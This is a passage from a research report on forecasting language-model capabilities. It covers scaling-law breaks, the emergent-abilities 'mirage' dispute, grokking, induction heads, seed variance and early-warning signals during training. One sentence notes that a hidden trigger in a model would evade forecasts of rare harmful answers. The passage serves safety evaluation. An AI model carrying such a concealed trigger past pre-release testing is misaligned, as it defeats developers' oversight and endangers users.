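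This is stronger evidence for smoothness than a fit to five or six models, and registering the curves in advance addresses the concern that somebody chose them afterwards. But the forecasts require the new model's scores on other tests, which nobody has until the model exists. When Ruan and colleagues forecast from training compute, the results were much worse, probably because model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. They note that Owen (2024) had fitted curves to compute in this way, pooling public models from different families. Within a single family, general ability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A developer could therefore use compute to forecast general ability, and general ability to forecast the dangerous ability, but the errors from both steps would add up.

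### Breaks that lie beyond the data

All of these forecasts assume that one formula describes both the small models and the large one. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope along the way. With a single break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is an error or loss and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or data. The break is at x = d. Well below d, the second bracket is practically 1 and an ordinary power law with exponent c₀ remains. Well above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁, so the error falls faster if c₁ is positive. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and further brackets add further breaks. Compared with four older formulas, this one gave the best extrapolation on 69 per cent of the image tasks and 75 per cent of the language tasks in a public collection of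 scaling results.

The formula can also describe a break that no fit would find. Let x be compute, measured so that the largest model tested so far is at 1, and take two possible curves for the error rate in per cent:

- Curve A: y = 50·x^(−0.1)
- Curve B: y = 50·x^(−0.1) · (1 + (x/2)^20)^(−0.05)

| Compute | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| 1/2 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
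| 2 | 46.7 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 40.6 | 10.2 |

Up to x = 1, the curves differ by less than three millionths of a percentage point. A test with 10,000 questions has a random error of about half a point, so neither the test nor any method of fitting can distinguish them. Testing the next model is of limited help, because at twice the compute curve B is only 1.6 points below the forecast, and after one more doubling the error has halved.

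Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained a transformer to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately, but only when the fit included runs with 720 or more examples. The formula is therefore most useful to a developer who has already seen the trend change and wants to know how it will continue.

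Long extrapolation is also difficult when the curve has no break. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws for loss hold for models as small as 4 million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They then estimated the same law several times from independent sets of runs. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged further out, mostly because the irreducible loss, the constant c in OpenAI's formula, is almost impossible to determine before the curve starts to flatten. Extrapolating across one order of magnitude worked well. OpenAI's forecast across four orders shows what careful engineering can achieve, but a developer with less uniform experiments should not assume the same accuracy.

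Lourie and colleagues also point out that models with the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities only if their pretraining data are the same. This condition matters more for safety. If a developer changes the data for its next model, the old relation between loss and danger may not hold, even if the developer forecasts the loss perfectly.

### Looking for an ability before it appears

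When small models score at chance level, their scores show no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by fine-tuning small models, or training them further on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss, meaning when they are weaker, than models that haven't been fine-tuned, and that with more examples, even weaker models rise above chance.

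They describe the score as flat down to a certain loss E and rising in a straight line below it:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score at chance level and A is the steepness of the rise. The point E depends on the number of training examples D, and they fit this relationship as E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C. To predict when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, they extrapolate this curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This replaces an impossible extrapolation in scale with a feasible one in the amount of training data, though the forecaster now has to assume that performance changes smoothly with the amount of data.

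They tried it on four benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using saved copies of open models from different stages of training. On each, the predicted loss at which the ability appears was within 0.1 of the true value. In the best cases they could predict an ability from models trained with a quarter of the compute at which it appears. At the fivefold yearly growth that Bengio and colleagues estimate, training compute quadruples in about ten months. That is enough time to prepare safeguards that already exist, but probably not to invent new ones.

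The method only works if a safety team has thought of the ability beforehand and has examples to train on. A team may lack either one, and examples of a dangerous ability may be hazardous to collect. Snell and colleagues also validated the method on abilities that larger models were known to have, so there was always a point of emergence to find.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a different gap, between the few prompts a developer can test and the far larger number users will send. A model may never give a harmful answer during testing and still give one after release. The method estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities.

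Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and sees no harmful answer. The most dangerous tenth of the prompts each have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of producing one, the most dangerous hundredth at least 1 in a million, and the single worst prompt 1 in 10,000. The probability rises a hundredfold each time the prompts become ten times rarer. If that continues, about one prompt in 100,000 will produce the harmful answer nearly every time, and a popular service would receive such a prompt within hours, which the developer could not have predicted by counting harmful answers in the test.

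The calculation assumes that the pattern among rare prompts extends to the rarest ones. A hidden trigger like those Dalrymple and colleagues worry about would break that pattern, because no prompt resembling it would have a raised probability. The forecast also applies only to the model under test, so the developer has to repeat it for each successor.

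## The dispute over emergent abilities in BIG-Bench

Developers can fine-tune small models to look for an ability only if they expect it. In 2022, researchers mostly at Google listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear without warning as models grew. Many of their examples came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Critics replied that the abilities seemed abrupt because of how researchers scored the tasks. If they are right, a developer can avoid such surprises by choosing a better metric. Otherwise, a low score on a dangerous task is weak evidence about the next model, whichever metric the developer uses.

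### Chance performance, then a rise

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concludes that nobody could have predicted such abilities from the smaller models' results. On a plot of score against training compute, performance typically stays near chance up to some critical scale, then rises to well above chance.

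Wei and colleagues gave eight examples from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table shows some of them. The last column, calculated from their compute figures, compares the first model above chance with the next smaller model in its family.

| Task | First model above chance | Training compute | Compute relative to next smaller model |
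|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 | 1.9 times |
| The same | LaMDA, 68 billion | 10^23 | 5 times |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 43 times |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 66 times |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 times |

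Some of these rises may have been gradual. Chinchilla's improvement on MMLU happened within six doublings of compute, and nobody had trained a model in between. GPT-3's arithmetic is a better candidate for a jump, since its score rose from near zero within about one doubling.

Word in Context also shows how easily people can misread the cause of a failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM then scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's compute. A safety team that finds a model incapable of something dangerous may likewise settle on a plausible but mistaken explanation, and so misjudge what the next model can do.

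Two of the researchers sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They listed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because their results were too noisy. The researchers found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. An ability also did not always appear at the same amount of compute. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more parameters and more compute did not, possibly because its training data were better.

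### The argument that emergence is a mirage

In 2023, a year before their study of multiple-choice forecasts, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. For answers of several tokens, their argument has four steps:

1. Within a model family, the loss per token falls smoothly as the models grow, for instance as a power law.
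2. The probability p of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token in it is right. If errors are independent, the score for an answer of k tokens is about p^k.
4. This score stays close to zero until p is high. A test with few questions then records no correct answers at all for the smaller models, and the ability seems to come from nowhere.

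For an answer of 20 tokens, the numbers are:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

As the per-token error rate falls, the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion, but the exact-match score barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 has an 85 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test. Someone who saw only that score of zero would conclude that the model could not do the task at all.

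Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent, but they still found the predicted pattern in GPT-3. They tested four versions of the model, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the ability appeared abruptly when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. This is strong evidence for these two tasks, because only the scoring changed.

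For BIG-Bench as a whole, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published results. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most tasks use these two metrics anyway, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families allow so many combinations that some may look emergent by chance.

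"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" re-scored one model family, LaMDA, directly, because BIG-Bench includes its outputs. On the tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created "emergence" in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but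 they don't show how many of the BIG-Bench jumps arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that some abilities do appear abruptly.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and judged it incomplete. In six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving among models that scored at chance, as the mirage argument requires. But they also saw jumps in multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is not a long string of tokens, and in written answers scored with metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply about the written answers. In their simulations, two such metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, fell sharply after a small rise in errors per token. The jumps in multiple-choice tasks are harder for them to explain.

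### Breaks that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, keeping the architecture and the mixture of training text fixed. When they plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size, the scores of models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

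To test the mirage argument, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold, but the Brier score improved earlier. They argue that this early improvement is not an ability to answer the questions, and the arithmetic supports them. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model can halve its score without using the question at all. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75.

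Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. They find that only the largest model beats the Brier score of uniform guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted. This assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect. If they did, the smooth improvement from confident guessing to uniform guessing would have hidden the point at which the ability appeared. Wei and colleagues had found a similar pattern in three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, where the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew, then separated at the scale at which accuracy rose.

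Du and colleagues nevertheless found a break in slope rather than a jump. Past the threshold, scores climb gradually as the loss falls, so a developer who tests often enough will see a weak version of the ability before a strong one. The evidence is narrow, since they tried continuous scores on only two collections of exam questions. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens.

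In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) looked for a hidden trend in the range where performance looks flat before an ability emerges. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and grouped the questions by difficulty, based on how well models below the point of emergence did on them. On the hard questions, performance first got worse with scale and then better. On the easy ones, it improved, declined, and then improved steadily.

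Suppose four models of increasing size score 35, 40, 38 and 35 per cent on the easy half of a test and 15, 10, 12 and 15 per cent on the hard half. Each model averages 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. If a fifth model scores 50 and 25 per cent, the average jumps to 37.5 per cent after staying flat across the first four models, even though their scores on each half had been changing.

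One of the hard questions asks from where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the negation. Wu and Lo suggest that models first get better at the wrong task, in this case answering the question as if the "not" were missing, and later learn the right one. This resembles Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy fell from model to model until GPT-4 reversed the trend. For the decline on easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows.

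They then used these trends to forecast the rise. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, averaged the curves, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU this method captured the rise, which an ordinary S-shaped fit missed. But they had located the threshold by eye on the full curve, and they chose the shapes of the fitted curves to match patterns they had already seen. A developer whose models all still perform at chance would have neither the full curve nor those patterns to work from. Their results also count against the view that emergence is purely a mirage, because under their own continuous score the jump disappeared for questions in Persian but remained for MMLU and arithmetic.

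### Which metric matters for safety

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove the mathematical core of the mirage argument in general form. If a quantity rises towards 1 and a test records only whether it has reached some threshold below 1, the result jumps from 0 to 1 however small the quantity's steps are. In their example, the quantity is 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the scale, and the threshold is 0.9. The result flips at λ = 10, although the quantity has risen by only 0.011 since λ = 9. If the answer has 20 independent parts, each right with probability 1 − 1/λ, and the probability that all are right must reach 0.9, the result flips at about λ = 190.

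Alpay and Alakkad also ran a less convincing, small experiment on nine models. On six problems that each required two correct numbers, eight models solved none and the ninth solved all six. They attribute the jump to the scoring, because partial credit rose gradually among the weaker models. However, partial credit also jumped, from 1 point out of 6 to 6, after rising only from 0 to 1 among those weaker models.

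The theorem does not determine which score matters. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo argues for partial credit on the grounds that a model that answers 376 to 100 plus 278 is much closer than one that answers −9.34. Wei replies that in arithmetic only the right result counts. Wei's standard is more appropriate for many kinds of harm. An attacker who breaks into a network may have to find a weakness, gain access, avoid detection and reach the data, and achieves little by completing all but one of the steps. If the attack has 20 steps, the table for 20 tokens applies to it too. Improving reliability per step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate from 12 to 82 per cent.

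In the worked example, suppose the cyberattack score is the percentage of 20-step attacks that a model completes. The unexpected rise from 40 to 65 would require reliability per step to rise only from 95.5 to 97.9 per cent. The developer could have had a correct Lipschitz bound on reliability per step and still been wrong about the score. The slope of p^k is k·p^(k−1), which can be as large as k, so with 20 steps, a limit of 1 percentage point per doubling on reliability per step allows the score to rise by up to 20 points per doubling.

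Real attacks differ from this model in two ways. A person who can carry out 19 of the steps and needs help with one is limited only by the AI model's reliability at that step, so partial credit is the right measure. An AI agent may also be able to retry failed steps. With three independent attempts at each step, a reliability of 80 per cent becomes 99.2 per cent, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 1 to 85 per cent without any improvement in the underlying AI model. The developer therefore has to choose the metric based on how the harm would come about, including who does which steps and whether failed steps can be retried.

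### An artefact can still be a surprise

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent abilities. That conclusion requires showing both that the jump comes from the metric and, separately, that somebody could have predicted it.

In the mirage argument, −log(score) equals k times the loss, so −log(score) follows a power law whenever the loss does. OpenAI used a relation of this form to forecast GPT-4's pass rate. A real break can also be predictable. By fine-tuning weaker models, Snell and colleagues predicted when the ability would appear on MMLU and school mathematics, two of the benchmarks where Du and colleagues found a threshold. Wei and colleagues were therefore too quick to infer that nobody could predict an ability that was absent in small models.

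Most tasks have no such forecast. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Addition is easy to re-score because the correct digits are known. For an ability that no model has yet shown, a safety team would have to guess which partial successes lead to full success. It may find the smooth measure only after an unforeseen jump, for which it would be equally unprepared whether the model or the metric caused it.

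Even a team that picks the right smooth measure in advance has to forecast it very accurately. Suppose it predicts that the next model will have a 95 per cent chance of completing each of the 20 steps in an attack, give or take 2 points. The success rate for the whole attack could then be anywhere from 23 to 54 per cent. If the team requires stronger safeguards at 40 per cent, it would not know whether it needs them.

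## Abrupt learning inside small training runs

Comparisons across scale rely on a handful of finished models, often with large gaps in scale between them. Changes during training are easier to study because researchers can save a network at hundreds of points in a single run and, if it is small enough, work out what changed inside it. In some of these runs, an ability appeared suddenly in the test scores after forming gradually inside the network.

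### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, where numbers start again at 0 after 96. They used half of the possible problems for training and the other half for testing. The network solved the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it hardly improved on the test problems until step 100,000 and came close to perfect on them only near step 1,000,000. They called this late generalisation grokking. Anyone who had stopped testing at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

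The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, where the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the problems, removing a further 1 per cent lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the training and test scores rose at almost the same time.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible problems, and then took the finished network apart. It adds a and b in four steps:

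1. It turns each number into an angle, 2πka/113 for a and 2πkb/113 for b, which places the numbers on a circle like the hours on a clock.
2. It combines the two angles into the angle for a + b. Going past 112 simply means going round the circle again.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.
4. It adds up the results for five values of k. With a single value, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to 1 for a clear decision.

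They could then measure how far this mechanism had developed at earlier points in training. The restricted loss is the network's loss with only the five frequencies kept in its output. The excluded loss is its loss on the training problems after removing those five, which harms performance much more if the network calculates its answers than if it has memorised them.

For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the training answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, both measures showed the mechanism forming, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell suddenly only after epoch 9,400, when the network lost its memorised answers. This was caused by weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Memorising and calculating both solve the training problems, but calculating can do so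 with smaller weights.

The ability therefore developed steadily for 8,000 epochs without appearing in ordinary test scores. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to measure only because they had already analyzed the finished network. They also acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the sudden improvement will happen.

Grokking depends on how researchers set up the training as well as on the task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it outside arithmetic, with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

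### Induction heads

A transformer layer carries out self-attention several times in parallel, and each of these parallel operations is an attention head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the circuit works like this (treating each word as one token):

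1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head matches the current "Mrs" against these records and gives most of its weight to "Dursley".
3. It copies "Dursley" into the prediction, which makes that word more probable.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th token with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed there in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability when it has the longer text.

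Induction heads formed during the same period of training, and the overall loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in a curve that otherwise flattened steadily. Some predictions got worse. For example, the first "Mrs Potter" in the story became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The causal evidence in small models is good. An ordinary one-layer model cannot form the circuit, which needs two attention heads in sequence, and its predictions never improve much with earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues changed attention so that one layer was enough to form the circuit, one-layer models acquired the ability to use earlier text, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For large models, they had only the coincidence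 in timing, sometimes from as few as 15 checkpoints, and another mechanism that formed in the same period could account for part of the improvement.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that loss fell suddenly at the same time as induction circuits formed, in a small labelling task. But the individual heads need not change suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

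### How jumps add up to a smooth loss

Few abilities visibly change the loss curve when a model learns them. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic, for instance, would have a microscopic effect, because the curve averages the loss over so many tokens.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report an abrupt change that was not visible in the model's loss. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter, using five random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a network's random starting weights and often the order of its training data. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

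This is weak evidence for a sudden change inside the model. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, and the model normally wrote the most probable letter each time. Both rules can turn a small change in probabilities into a jump in the score, as in the dispute over metrics. Hong and Hong also studied only one design and one small text, and did not examine the model's internals.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a general explanation of how loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. It assumes that knowledge comes in separate units, which a model has either learned or not, and that models learn the most useful units first. It also assumes that how often predictions need a unit follows a power law, so a few units are needed very often and most are needed rarely.

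For example, let 61 per cent of predictions need skill 1, 15 per cent skill 2 and 7 per cent skill 3, with the share falling as 0.61/k² for skill k. The loss is 1 on a prediction whose skill is missing and 0 on one whose skill the model has learned. The average loss is then the share of predictions that need a missing skill:

| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in loss when the next skill arrives |
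|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

Learning ten times as many skills cuts the loss to about a tenth, so the loss follows a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also follows a power law in model size. But the model learns skill 1,001 all at once. The loss on the predictions that need that skill falls from 1 to 0, while the average loss falls by a thousandth of its value.

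Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. Each subtask asked whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly along a power law.

The pattern is less clear in real language. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. One suggested explanation is that most predictions draw on many skills. That is possible, but gradually improving skills would produce the same curves, so the curves do not show that knowledge comes in separate units. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the separate-units model often predicts accurately how loss falls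 with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the idea to explain why a larger model gains less when training repeats the same text, since repetition adds no new rare skills.

Although simplified, the model explains how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. If the model is right, a developer with an accurate loss forecast, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, could infer how many skills the next system will have, but not which ones. To predict a dangerous skill, the developer would also have to know how often the training text requires it.

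### Identical models with different seeds

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so each point on a plot of ability against size represents a single run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models at each size, differing only in their random seed. The main task was addition with the digits of the answer in reverse order. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits.

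At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well to the longer numbers and others poorly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one.

Suppose a successful training run scores 90 per cent on a task and a failed one scores 5 per cent. If the chance of success rises from 10 to 30, 50 and 70 per cent over four model sizes, the average score rises steadily from 13.5 to 30.5, 47.5 and 64.5 per cent. But a developer who trains one model at each size might get scores of 5, 5, 90 and 90 per cent. No single run scores near the average, so a forecast that limited how fast the average rises would not have ruled out the jump.

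Two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously if the loss on each token does, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the clusters. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomly reinitialized its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark, using 80 seeds per mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one cluster of runs scored near zero and the other scored 25 per cent or more. The loss on the answers was also clustered, but the loss on the training text was not.

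The MMLU result partly reflects answer format. Models in the low cluster failed to give a valid choice at all, whereas guessing would score 25 per cent. On the same mixture, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored at least 25 per cent with nearly every seed, so larger models may be more consistent. Barez and colleagues cite a study of language models trained with different seeds in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though some runs differed substantially.

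The addition experiments also contain a real threshold. Highly successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers or, in a separate series, at two attention heads per layer, but most seeds succeeded only at larger sizes. So if a developer trains one model of a given size and it fails a dangerous task, another model of the same size trained with a different seed might pass it.

### Forecasting an ability during training

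Nanda and colleagues found their warning signs after the abrupt change had happened. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to use the previous-token head as an advance warning that a model would learn to copy repeated passages. Induction heads make this copying possible, and the previous-token head forms the first half of their circuit.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings but different seeds. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when any head in the first layer gave enough of its attention to the previous token. This typically happened 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 per cent of the run. The models acquired the ability in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The best rule based on training loss matched the order equally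 well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe set the margin of error by measuring how far the forecasts missed on 15 of the runs and choosing a range wide enough to cover 90 per cent of such misses. The range was 300 steps wide and contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs. Ignoring the alarm and always forecasting the same time would have required a range of 1,750 steps to cover all 30 runs.

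To test for false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not acquire the ability, ten on text without repetition and five with only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attention to the previous token is useful in itself, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn to copy. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same check removed these false alarms and still gave a typical warning of 1,900 steps. Across both kinds of language, the rule suited to each gave no false alarms in 33 runs where the model could not learn to copy. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

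Howe fixed and published the rule before training new models for the blind tests. The forecast range contained the true time in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in nine out of ten with a different language. But a further experiment showed that the rule had succeeded by luck. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe then replaced the fixed gap with a proportion, predicting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the number of steps at which the alarm went off. This prediction was correct in all five runs of a new blind test, at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

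### How far this carries to large models

Howe gives several reasons why the method is not ready for the largest models. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. A company trains its largest model once, so it has no set of identical runs to calibrate the forecast and no runs in which the ability cannot form. Changing the training method can alter the timing. Nobody knows why the alarm comes at about 84 per cent of the way to the ability, or whether that figure holds for other abilities.

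The lack of a known precursor seems the hardest of these to overcome. A previous-token head is a component of the induction circuit, so it has to form before the circuit can work. Nobody has identified a comparable component for planning a cyberattack, which probably draws on many skills. A signal that requires no knowledge of the mechanism would avoid the problem, but Howe's attempt at one failed. In grokking experiments, it seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, then raised false alarms on new runs.

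Gradual preparation inside a model also occurs outside arithmetic, and the broadest evidence for this concerns induction heads. Howe found that the previous-token head formed before the copying ability in three families of public language models. One version of OLMo-2 saved during training had the head but could not yet copy. Barez and colleagues cite two other cases in language models. In one, attention patterns that track grammar formed before scores on a grammar test rose. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was still on a plateau.

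The case is weaker for grokking. Pretraining differs from these experiments in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes through the data, and Barez and colleagues report that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to it. They add that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers have usually studied a finished mechanism and then traced it back through saved copies of the model, which a developer cannot do for an ability that no model has yet acquired.

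## The arrival of reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who study abrupt learning in small networks usually keep the training method fixed. From late 2024, the developers of the largest models changed the method itself. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Training of this kind repeats four steps:

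1. The model attempts a problem many times and writes out its working each time.
2. A program checks the final result of each attempt.
3. An update to the weights makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.
4. The developer moves on to new problems, including harder ones as the model improves.

Nobody has to grade the model's reasoning steps, so a developer can expand this training as fast as it can find problems and computers. Reasoning models also use more computation while answering. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation to produce, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning take about a hundred times as much as 200.

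### A jump and a steeper slope

The research institute Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four metrics:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150
- the logarithm of the time horizon, a measure of how long a software task a model can complete
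- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no external tools.

Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves for each metric. One was a single straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and one was a line that could change slope once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five bent upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

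A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on later data. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the data and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. The main conclusions held under all four ways it prepared the data, one of which counted only models that set a record.

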